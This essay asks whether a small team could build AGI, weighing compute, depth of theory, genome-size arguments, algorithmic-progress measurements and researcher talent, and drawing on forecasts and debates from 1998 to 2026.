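# Could a small team build AGI? Team size, talent and depth of theory

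## The claim that a small group could build general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about how many people it would take to build one. In a 2005 exchange that reached SL4, a mailing list for people who expected superhuman AI, the software engineer Michael Wilson wrote that the first AGI might well be designed by "one mad genius", perhaps with a team of implementers. Corwin (2005) disagreed in *Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*, arguing that AI has too many hard parts for one person to work out enough of the design.

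The two were closer than they sound, since Corwin did not think the job needed a whole research centre either. Part of the trouble is that "a small team could do it" can mean at least four things:

- (a) The insight claim: a small group could find the missing key insight, a single idea that yields a large jump in capability.
- (b) The first-build claim: a small group could turn that insight into a first working system, given as much time as it needs.
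- (c) The race claim: a small group could do this before larger rivals get there.
- (d) The copying claim: a small group could reproduce the system once the method is public.

The race claim adds a time limit to the first-build claim. The copying claim is much weaker, and could hold even if the original work took thousands of people. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects AGI to come from a brain-like learning algorithm that nobody has found yet, largely accepts it. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that once the method is public, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence (an AI system far better than people at essentially all intellectual work).

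The atomic bomb shows how the insight claim can be true while the first-build claim is false. Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction alone in London in 1933. Twelve years later, a project with more than 100,000 workers produced the first bomb. Most of them built or ran the plants that made the uranium and plutonium. More insight would not have got Szilard a bomb, because by then fissile material was scarce.

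In mathematics there is little gap between idea and product, since whoever finds the proof has the finished product. Cannell, in an online discussion of AI risk, endorsed another commenter's complaint that Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute, an early AI-risk organisation, thought of AGI as something like an unsolved maths problem that a few people might solve in a basement. If AGI is like that, the insight claim and the first-build claim are either both true or both false. If it is more like the atomic bomb, a brilliant small group could get all the ideas right and still not have a working system.

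### What counts as general intelligence

"Roughly the full range of intellectual work" is a loose threshold, and people set it at very different levels. OpenAI's 2018 charter, as 吴 (2026) reports it in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) takes ten cognitive domains from psychology's standard model of human abilities, adapts human test batteries to machines, and counts a system as AGI if it matches a well-educated adult. On this scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory the worst gap. Byrnes wants to see an AI write a business plan, found the company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, with no human stepping in.

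Differences in how AGI is defined move forecasts by decades. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares two forecasts. The *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. A panel of experts and forecasters gives a median date of 2050, and its definition requires beating top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical tasks for at most five times the human cost. Some of that gap is disagreement about progress, but it is hard to tell how much.

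AI can do a great deal in late 2026, but unevenly. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) collects the results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the goal in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. Within days of the release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. As of 10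 September, the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny.

Astra does less well on long, messy work and is still some way from being able to run Byrnes's billion-dollar company. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles real office processes, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. The same article describes a San Francisco shop managed by an AI that fell behind on its rent, approved leave requests without scrutiny and lost $62,000 in four months.

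People in the field disagree about whether AGI already exists. After Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither offered a definition or a test. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found veterans of the field on both sides. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, because the range of things people could ask of them was open-ended. Joscha Bach, who was working on AGI long before the term became popular, thinks a truly intelligent system would be compact and would learn more than people do from far less reading.

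If Huang is right that AGI has arrived, a large company built the first one, and only the claim about copying it is left to argue about. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*, puts the hardware at more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors. Byrnes and Bach think AGI will need a different paradigm, or broad approach to building AI, from LLMs. In their view, the size of OpenAI's staff is therefore little evidence of what AGI will take. By Bach's standard, a system that must read the whole internet fails however well it performs, so any system that passes will be cheap to train, though it may still be very hard to discover.

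A forecast about team size therefore depends heavily on whether LLMs will reach general intelligence with further improvement. Two people who agree about what teams of different sizes can do may still make different forecasts because they give different odds on LLMs getting there.

### Models, training and compute

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training finds good values for them. In the first stage for an LLM, the model predicts the next word fragment in a stretch of text, and its parameters are then shifted slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers repeat this over trillions of fragments. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as coding problems, an automatic scorer grades the results, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success.

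All of this is arithmetic, so it takes compute, the computing power used to train, test or run AI systems. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for the first stage is six operations per parameter per fragment of text, so a model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the text, needs a hundred times as much compute.

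In mid-2026, before Astra existed, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these quantities, was that of xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The H800, a data-centre chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, but in practice chips run well below peak. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% of peak for the first stage of training. At that rate, one H800 would need between 45,000 and 110,000 years to match Grok 4's training run, and a hundred thousand would need between five months and a little over a year. Training compute for the leading language models is also growing by a factor of five each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

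Figures like these usually cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that final runs took roughly a tenth of it. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. Final runs also took a minority of this kind of spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax.

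The total cost of development can rise even when the final training run shrinks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that GPT-5 had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5 but probably cost more to develop. The total development cost is the relevant figure for someone who wants to build the first AGI. Someone who wants to copy it can skip many of the experiments and pay for little more than the final run.

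That makes the copying claim more plausible from the outset, though the evidence from these companies is thin. If followers learn from the leaders, they should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax does, and according to Anthropic it had also learned from a leader by harvesting more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. But Z.ai is a follower too, and its share is similar to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive, which seems right for a sample of three.

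### Theory, talent and staff

Compute at least has a unit. The other inputs in the dispute are harder to pin down, and theory is the hardest.

Theory depth is how much of a working design follows from understood principles rather than from trial and error, hand-entered knowledge or scale alone. Bridge engineers can calculate loads before construction, while LLM developers try ideas at small scale and see which still work at a larger one. The share of compute that goes to the final run is a crude measure of theory depth. If researchers could derive the right design on paper, that share would be close to 100%, so the 10% in the spending figures above suggests fairly shallow theory.

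A high share is only a sign of understanding, because a company that copies another's methods without understanding them will also have a high share. Artificial training data also makes the share harder to interpret, since generating it uses compute but isn't an experiment. A better measure would be how often researchers correctly predict an experiment's result before running it, but outsiders rarely see that.

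Talent is the ability of individual researchers, as distinct from their number. It includes research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments and ideas are worth pursuing. Pay and past results are the obvious proxies for talent, but both also reflect the resources a researcher had. Someone with an excellent record at a frontier laboratory (an organisation that trains the most capable models of its time) also had that laboratory's chips and colleagues. A fair comparison would be to give several researchers the same problem and the same compute and see who gets furthest.

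Staff effort is naturally measured in person-years, where one person-year is one person working for one year. Byrnes guesses that getting from a new paradigm's first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0–30 person-years. Thirty person-years could be ten people working for three years or 360 people working for a month, and those two groups would probably not get equally far. Estimates therefore also need to give headcount and calendar time, and the race claim depends on calendar time.

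### Where a team ends

A ten-person team that built AGI would have used chips from a supply chain with an enormous workforce, open-source software, decades of published research, text that much of humanity wrote, and probably somebody else's data centre. If all of those contributors count, every team is enormous and there is no point asking whether a small one could build AGI. But counting only the company's employees can understate the team's size, because a project could lower its headcount by moving its engineers to a contractor.

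Corwin used Google to illustrate a version of this problem. Corwin argued that Sergey Brin and Larry Page, remembered as two graduate students with a simple idea, relied on other people to design the cluster of machines that Google ran on, the Google File System that held its data, and MapReduce, the software that spread its computations over many machines. Those people's work shaped the company in ways that the founders had not planned.

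A workable rule is to count everyone who works on the system at the project's direction, whether as employee, contractor or volunteer, and to exclude people whose products the project takes off the shelf. This includes data labellers the project hires, but not Linux developers or the staff of a chip company that sells to anyone. Off-the-shelf inputs should be reported in money or FLOP alongside the person-years, because a forecast about ten people is very different from one about ten people with $2 billion of rented chips.

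The same rule has to apply to large companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, SpaceX rents out data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a small group that rents is doing what its large rivals also do. There is also capacity to rent, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than the frontier labs. Paying for enough of it would be harder, as OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026.

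In-house work should count towards a team's size only if nothing on the market could have replaced it. Otherwise, a laboratory that builds its own data centre would look bigger than one that rents an identical building. AI systems that do research count as compute, because the project pays for their computing time. A group that trains its system on the answers of somebody else's AGI has shown only that an existing AGI can be copied.

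*The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) describes Google's Stanford prototype, which covered 24 million web pages and kept all its data in about 109 gigabytes. The prototype used off-the-shelf operating systems, Linux and Solaris, and off-the-shelf equipment donated by IBM, Intel and Sun, but it had its own storage layer, BigFiles, which spread large files over several file systems. Brin and Page credit Scott Hassan and Alan Steremberg as "critical" to the development, so at least four people built it. By Brin and Page's own comparison, the prototype already gave better results than the big commercial search engines for most queries, although it was slow and the largest rival claimed an index about four times the size.

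The system Corwin had in mind came later. Ghemawat, Gobioff and Leung, who built Google's file system, report in *The Google File System* (2003) that the largest cluster held hundreds of terabytes on more than a thousand machines. They designed it for Google's own workloads because earlier file systems rested on assumptions that no longer fit. No product on the market would have worked, so the people who built the file system count toward the size of the team.

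Corwin was right about the Google that people were using in 2005. But his example is much weaker evidence against the idea that a handful of people can build the first version of something important, since four people had done so in 1998 and had beaten larger companies on quality. Brin and Page expected to reach the limits of their operating systems at around 100 million pages, and thought that going far beyond that would make everything much more complex. But a search engine is already useful at 24 million pages. It is much less clear that AGI has a comparable early version, small enough for four people to build and already general.

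## How much a deeper theory would save

People who hope to build AGI with a small team usually expect a better theory to make up for the missing staff. Yudkowsky once revised a plan for this reason. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed to build a "seed AI" ideally by 2005, and by 2010 at the latest. A seed AI is a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself. The first version of the plan called for a whole industry. Volunteers would write the core as open-source software, companies would find profitable uses for it, and their improvements would be added to the core. Yudkowsky wrote that a mind was "simply too complex" for any single project with realistic funding.

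After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note saying that much of this was obsolete. A private research team would now design the seed AI in three stages, and the industry might be unnecessary. He attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, and kept the industry as a fallback in case the problem proved harder.

The note cites a design document in support, but no working program. The original plan also gives a good reason to be suspicious of the new one. It explains that early AI researchers planned small projects on feeble computers, and so adopted theories of the mind that promised success with those resources. A new institute that has very few staff, and then adopts a theory that implies so few are enough, is open to the same charge.

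Even the first version left more room for small teams than it seems to. Yudkowsky expected the institute to grow to a couple of dozen people. He thought they might miss the 2010 deadline but could probably succeed with unlimited time. He wanted an industry mostly because it would make the work go faster.

A deeper theory could save work in two ways. Researchers might be able to predict which designs will succeed and so skip most of their experiments, or they might find a design that needs far less compute, data or code than present ones. The saving from prediction is limited, because even with perfect foresight OpenAI would still have had to pay for its final training runs, which cost about $500 million in 2024 by Denain and Wu's estimate. It would also have needed fewer staff, since most researchers presumably work on the experiments. Yudkowsky and Byrnes are betting on a better design,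 and nobody knows of a similar limit on how much that could save.

### Could the insights fit on one page?

The economist Robin Hanson objected to this kind of bet in September 1998, on a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. Yudkowsky had described the history of AI as a few big wins in a wasteland of failures. He listed five wins: the speech-understanding system HEARSAY II, David Marr's theory of vision, neural networks, the analogy-making program Copycat, and EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that invented its own rules of thumb.

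Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, replied that expertise consists of a great many little insights, which people pick up over years of reading and practice. He reasoned that if half a dozen insights explained most of the progress, somebody could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else, which is plainly not so.

In *Re: Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1998) replied the same day with the example of general relativity. Its essential idea takes two sentences to state (most of the first is "Gravity isn't a force, it's a curvature of space-time") but years to understand. He then more or less wrote Hanson's page, with a sentence or two on each of the five wins. For neural networks, he advises capturing a pattern in many small, trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly.

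This answers the argument as Hanson put it. If a short statement can take years to learn to use, the failure of one-page crash courses doesn't show that AI has no big insights. But this helps a small team less than it seems to, because the number of people needed depends on whether the little insights have already been found. If they are in the textbooks, one able person can absorb them in ten years, and a few such people can carry on from there. A larger group has an advantage if the insights still have to be found, because it can look in more places at once.

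In hindsight, the 1998 page's line on neural networks is a fair description of the principle behind LLMs. But the page stated four other ideas with equal confidence, and readers had no way to tell which would succeed. They also lacked the computing power to use the right one, since the fastest supercomputer of 1998 managed roughly 10¹² operations a second and would have needed more than ten million years for Grok 4's training run.

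Lenat had drawn the opposite lesson from EURISKO. According to Hanson, Lenat concluded that the field had already found most of the big wins, and that progress now meant collecting very many small pieces of knowledge. Lenat's slogan was that intelligence is ten million rules, and he started the Cyc project to have people write them down. At twenty rules per person per working day, that would take about 2,000 person-years. Yudkowsky replied "Lenat's wrong", arguing that Cyc had failed all its major goals.

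LLMs suggest that each of them was half right. A few general ideas achieve a lot, but the resulting systems also learn an enormous amount of particular knowledge from trillions of fragments of text. Lenat was right about how much knowledge was needed, but wrong to think that people would have to enter so much of it by hand, which is what would have made the project so large.

Later that month Hanson (1998), in *Re: AI big wins*, added an argument from diminishing returns. A programmer with a list of ideas for changing a system's basic architecture tries the most promising or easiest ones first, so the big wins should get rarer. This argument applies to ideas already on the list and has less force against someone who thinks the crucial idea isn't on anybody's list yet. Clark (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, agreed that Hanson had a good point about little insights but asked what would happen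 if their rate of discovery increased astronomically. In that case even a billion of them might not require many people.

### What the measurements say

By one much-quoted estimate, better algorithms cut the compute that language models needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that gain came from. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Most improvements individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they made the modern model 7.9 times as efficient as one of an older design, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

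Gundlach and colleagues could explain most of the rest with two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One is the move from the LSTM, a network that reads text one step at a time, to the Transformer, which can compare all parts of a passage at once. The other is the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. They reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold at 2023 compute levels. The Transformer accounts for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule for 3.7, which multiply to about 1,300. Everything else accounts for a factor of about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the two changes make up 88% of the total.

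This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view that a few insights account for most of the progress. The Chinchilla rule, that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion as compute grows, would even fit on Hanson's page. But a small team would have struggled to find it. Researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to establish the rule, and they were correcting an earlier one that came partly from experiments on models that were too small.

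The large gains also went mainly to people who already had a lot of compute. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2017 levels of compute gives a figure of about 77 times. A group that hopes to make up for a lack of compute with better ideas would want the biggest gains at small scale instead. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the pattern as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to how much is still to come.

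I would not lean too hard on the exact percentages.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the systems they were explaining. They also left better training data out of the total because the estimates were too uncertain. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues, from experience and without detailed evidence, that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. If so, part of the apparent progress in theory is closer to Lenat's kind of work, which was patiently collecting good material.

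### The simple core of intelligence

Byrnes thinks that the biggest insight of all is still missing. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which LLMs lack, and that developers make up for its absence with huge amounts of compute and engineering. His evidence is the human brain:

1. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with six or so layers.
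2. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which is small.
3. Not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees.
4. People with this one brain design invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with survival on the African savannah.

A classic experiment supports the premise about the cortex. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT rewired the brains of ferrets soon after birth so that signals from the eyes reached the region that normally handles hearing. The group reported in 2000 that the region came to respond to visual patterns, and that the ferrets reacted to lights as if they saw them. So at least some of the cortex can learn whatever it receives. But the cortex isn't perfectly uniform. Its fourth layer, for example, is thick in the visual cortex and barely present in the motor cortex. The cortex also depends on older brain structures that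 help determine what an animal wants and attends to, and part of the explanation for intelligence may lie in those structures.

Byrnes's fallback argument is that even if the cortex isn't the secret to intelligence, the design of the whole brain still has to fit in the genome. His case therefore depends mostly on the genome.

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes 2 bits to record, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. This is an upper bound on the information in the sequence, much of which is repetitive. Natural selection seems to preserve only about a tenth of the sequence, or just under 80 megabytes, and a good part of that concerns organs other than the brain, such as the liver and bones.

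The genome is too small to specify each of the brain's connections. An adult brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, and the genome has about one bit for every 16,000 of them. General rules and learning must therefore produce most of the wiring, and to that extent Byrnes is right.

It is less clear that 775 megabytes is small for a team. At 40 characters a line, it would be about 19 million lines of code. Even 80 megabytes would be two million lines, or 200 person-years of work at 10,000 lines per programmer per year. AI coding tools have made code much easier to produce, but somebody still has to know what to write. The upper bound is compatible with a core that fits on a few pages, but also with a program far larger than any small team could write.

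The comparison with chimpanzees gives a smaller number. Geneticists who compared the two genomes in 2005 counted about 35 million single-letter differences, which would take roughly 40 megabytes to list. About half arose in the human lineage, and most of those probably have no effect. So the step from ape to human was small, as Byrnes says. But nervous systems had been evolving for more than 500 million years by then, and an engineer has to build the ape's abilities too.

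#### What the genome leaves out

Some critics say that counting base pairs misses most of the design, because a sequence does nothing without machinery to read it. Genes encode the enzymes and other molecules that read genes, which partly answers this objection, but the egg cell has to supply the first set. Physics also contributes, since a protein chain folds into shape without any instructions for folding. An engineer working on a chip can't rely on that physics, so if the brain relies on some physical process that is awkward to compute, the program could be much longer than the genome.

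How much longer is unknown, but the objection probably doesn't defeat the argument. Yeast cells have much the same basic machinery as human cells and obey the same physics, so neither can explain human intelligence. Someone who needs only the brain's learning rule can leave out most of the cell.

The environment is a more serious gap. A genome doesn't produce a physicist without some twenty years of experience and a culture that already has physics. People anatomically much like us have existed for around 300,000 years, but have had writing for only about the last 5,000. Science came from a very large number of people passing on what they learned over thousands of generations.

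Byrnes points out that learners can supply structure that their surroundings lack. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had never been exposed to a grammatical language created one of their own. This is striking evidence that people do more than absorb what is around them, although the children did it as a community, after new schools had brought them together. To provide a learning environment, a small team would need compute more than extra staff, because the text, video and simulated worlds already exist but the system still has to learn from them.

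#### Thousands of specialised parts

Cannell endorsed a complaint about the Singularity Institute from a commenter who held a rival view of general intelligence. On this view, a general intelligence is a collection of thousands or even millions of specialised components, such as one for playing chess and one for booking flights, and looks general because there are so many of them. Its design would be far too long for a few people to hold in their heads.

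Dividing the genome's 775 megabytes among a million parts leaves 775 bytes for each, or about twenty lines of program text. That makes a million separately designed parts very unlikely. A thousand parts would get 775 kilobytes each, which is plenty, so the size of the genome doesn't rule out a thousand.

Still, specialised parts don't need separate designers. Literate adults have a patch of cortex that responds especially to written words, and writing is much too recent for evolution to have produced a reading module, so learning must have created it. Similarly, LLM developers didn't write separate components for translation and poetry. The rival picture may well be right that a finished mind has many specialised parts, but we can infer little from that about how many people it takes to build a system that can learn them.

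#### Short to state, hard to find

Even if the core is short, finding it could be extremely hard. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible files of 1,000 bytes, a number with more than 2,400 digits, and almost none of them does anything useful. Researchers can use a theory to decide which parts of that space to ignore.

Byrnes accepts this, and uses it to answer people who say that somebody would have found the core by now. Researchers were confused about causal inference for decades before Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework for it. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open when he wrote in 2025, despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that a proof might be elegant and still take a very long time to find.

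He also concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when they could have appeared years before. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Few people were working hard on luggage, but thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for better learning algorithms, so an overlooked core would have to be much harder to find than the wheeled suitcase was.

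One way around the search is to copy the brain without understanding it. But Connell and Livingston (2007) observe in *Four Paths to AI* that without a theory it is hard to tell which details matter. Aeroplanes, for example, turned out not to need feathers or flapping. Byrnes would first work out how the brain works in broad outline. He expects some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers to then help researchers fill in the details quickly. A small team could build on all that work once it had the outline, but the many theories of the cortex still contradict one another.

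### Compute in place of theory

Evolution produced the human brain with no theory, by trying variations and keeping what worked. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, estimated in 2020 that all the nervous systems in our ancestry performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP in total, which is 200 trillion times the compute used to train Grok 4. This gives an idea of how much compute a search can take when only its results guide it. It isn't a forecast of what AGI will require, since nobody needs to search the way evolution did.

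AI developers are somewhere in between. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, argues that researchers have repeatedly overrated their own understanding. Building their knowledge of a problem into a system helps for a while, but then a more general method with much more compute overtakes it. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

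Sutton objects to building in the contents of minds, such as ideas about space or objects, because their complexity is endless. He does not object to theory in general. He wants people to build in the methods that can discover such things, and those methods had theory behind them. The statistical models that won in speech recognition came out of probability theory, and modern vision systems use convolution, the idea that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. Sutton and Byrnes both think that the learning method can be simple while the knowledge is vast. They disagree about whether the method will take little compute to run.

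A project that follows Sutton's lesson needs far fewer staff, because nobody has to write ten million rules, but it needs a great deal of compute instead. His argument is therefore encouraging for a small team only if the team has access to that compute.

Yudkowsky's half-joking "Moore's Law of Mad Science" is that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. The serious idea is that people need less ability to do the same thing as hardware gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. He doesn't claim that the law gives a date, and it couldn't give one even if it were exactly true, because nobody knows what the minimum IQ is now.

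The same reasoning lets us roughly compare theory with compute. AGI comes within reach when a project can get more compute than it would need to build AGI with present knowledge, so a theory that cuts that need a hundredfold helps as much as a hundredfold rise in the compute the project can get. A rise of that size took about ten years when available compute doubled every eighteen months, and takes just under three at the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports for leading training runs.

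Known algorithms are improving as well. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), collects three estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. If the two trends were independent, the field would gain a factor of fifteen a year, and a hundredfold theoretical advantage would be worth about twenty months. They probably aren't independent, since the largest algorithmic gains that Gundlach and colleagues found depend on growing scale. Even so, the faster the large laboratories grow, the sooner a given insight loses its value as a head start. This doesn't change Byrnes's view, because he expects the missing core to save far more than a factor of a hundred.

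### Has theory guided the frontier?

LLMs are the best evidence that broad ability doesn't require a deep theory, provided there is enough compute and text. In the 1999 version of his plan, Yudkowsky denied that AI was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". That phrase now reasonably describes how the most capable systems came about, though it leaves out a lot of engineering.

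The success of LLMs is much weaker evidence on whether a deeper theory would have taken fewer resources, since nobody had one to try. It does lower the odds, because each new thing that LLMs learn to do leaves less for a missing core to explain. The main evidence left for Byrnes is that GPT-6 Astra still does poorly at long, messy work, and that such models use far more compute and text than a child does.

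*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by theorists, acknowledges that developers still train neural networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in their daily work. The paper is still optimistic, and points to a few places where theory or simple laws already help.

Scaling laws are the best-known example. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. The reducible part of the loss follows L = a × C^(−α), where C is compute and α is a measured exponent. Developers can fit the curve to small models and predict how a large one will do before paying to train it. With α at 0.05, close to an influential 2020 measurement, halving the reducible loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. If a new design raised α to 0.06,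 halving it would take about 100,000 times as much. A small increase in the exponent therefore saves a lot of compute at large scale, and a theory of how to achieve one would be extremely valuable. But scaling laws come from measurement, and theorists are still trying to explain them. As Simon and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can yet predict the exponent reliably from first principles.

The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, is a better case for theory proper. Before training, developers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. The best value for a small model is usually wrong for a large one, and trying many values on a large model is prohibitively expensive. The theory writes the learning rate as η = η₀ × (width)^c, where width is the number of units in a layer, and describes what happens as the width grows without limit.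 For most choices of exponents such as c, training either becomes unstable or makes no progress. Some of the remaining choices leave the network's internal features fixed, and μP is the choice that lets those features keep changing during training. Because mathematics determines the exponents, developers can find η₀ on a small model and use it on a large one.

The saving can be large. Trying fifty settings on a full-size model takes the compute of fifty full training runs, but trying them on a model that needs 1% of the compute takes only half that of one full run. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) counts μP as a notable achievement of modern deep-learning theory. Theory of this kind also lets a small group do work that would otherwise take a large budget.

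The method has fairly clear limits, though. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theoretical work on LLMs, cites extensive experiments that confirmed the method but found it sensitive to details of a model's architecture. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) points to research in which the benefit appears mainly early in training, unless developers also adjust weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters from growing too large. The mathematics concerns infinitely wide networks, so it doesn't fully explain why the method works as well as it does on real ones. The theory also only covers how to scale up a design that developers already have, so it doesn't help them decide what to design.

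Simon and colleagues reply to the complaint that theorists have had decades to do better. They argue that large neural networks that work well are recent, so there is now far more to measure, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. They compare deep learning with the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics, and with aeroplanes, which people built largely by trial and error before aerodynamics matured. The comparison is encouraging for theorists, but it counts against a small team's hope of getting to AGI first by understanding it, since in both cases the theory came after the machine and partly because of it. With the atomic bomb, the physics came first, and a team following Byrnes's route would need AGI to happen in that order.

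Recent advances look more like the steam engine, which was in use before there was a theory to explain it. Grouped-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs when it runs, has been common in large models since 2023. Chickering, Wang and colleagues derived the μP rules for it in *GQA-μP* (2026), and they know of no earlier derivation.

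## How much the quality of researchers matters

Nobody has a deep theory of intelligence yet, so a small team that relies on one needs someone who can discover it. How much an exceptional researcher can make up for a lack of staff depends on how individual work combines into a result.

When the task is to find an insight, the result depends on the best person in the group. If one member proves the theorem, it doesn't matter that everyone else failed. When the task is a large volume of engineering, everyone's work adds up, and ten ordinary programmers can replace one who is ten times as fast. Some systems fail if any part fails, so the result depends on the worst piece of work. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer called this the O-ring theory of production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

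Suppose research ability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). About one researcher in six is then more than 1 standard deviation (SD) above average, and about one in 740 is more than 3 SD above. The best of ten randomly chosen researchers will typically be about 1.5 SD above average, and the best of a thousand about 3.2 SD. Hiring a thousand researchers instead of ten therefore raises the expected ability of the best one by only about 1.7 SD.

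If the ten come from a pool whose average is 3 SD higher, their best member should be about 4.5 SD above the original average, well ahead of the best of the thousand. A group drawn from the original pool would need more than 200,000 researchers to include somebody that good.

If a group's output is instead the sum of what its members produce, the thousand produce far more than the ten. If each SD of ability doubles a person's output, each of the selected ten does the work of eight average people, so together they do the work of 80, against 1,000 for the larger group. Each SD would have to multiply output by 4.6 for the ten to match the thousand.

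Care matters greatly when one faulty part can make the whole system fail. A system of 1,000 parts that each work with probability 99.9% has a 37% chance of working. At 99% per part, the chance is about 0.004%. The selected ten would presumably make fewer mistakes, but each would have to build a hundred parts. Most engineers also test parts and repair the bad ones, so success again depends largely on how much work the team can do.

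Building AGI probably involves good ideas, a great deal of code and data, and training runs that one unnoticed bug can spoil. Exceptional ability therefore supports the claim that a small group could find the key insight more than the claim that it could build the first working system.

### Geniuses and their assistants

Yudkowsky's *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008) argues that merely strong researchers are not enough. He describes a lunch with the head of a corporate AGI project, who had plenty of computing power and better academic credentials and more experience than Yudkowsky, but turned out to be a creationist. This convinced him that people didn't have to pass any test before starting an AGI project. He judged the typical attendee at AGI conferences to be an above-average scientist, but not at the level of leading mainstream AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Peter Norvig.

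He explains this as a selection effect. McCarthy took on general intelligence in the field's early days, when nobody knew how hard it was. By 2008, someone as able as Norvig knew it was out of reach and worked on something else, which left the problem to people who underestimated it.

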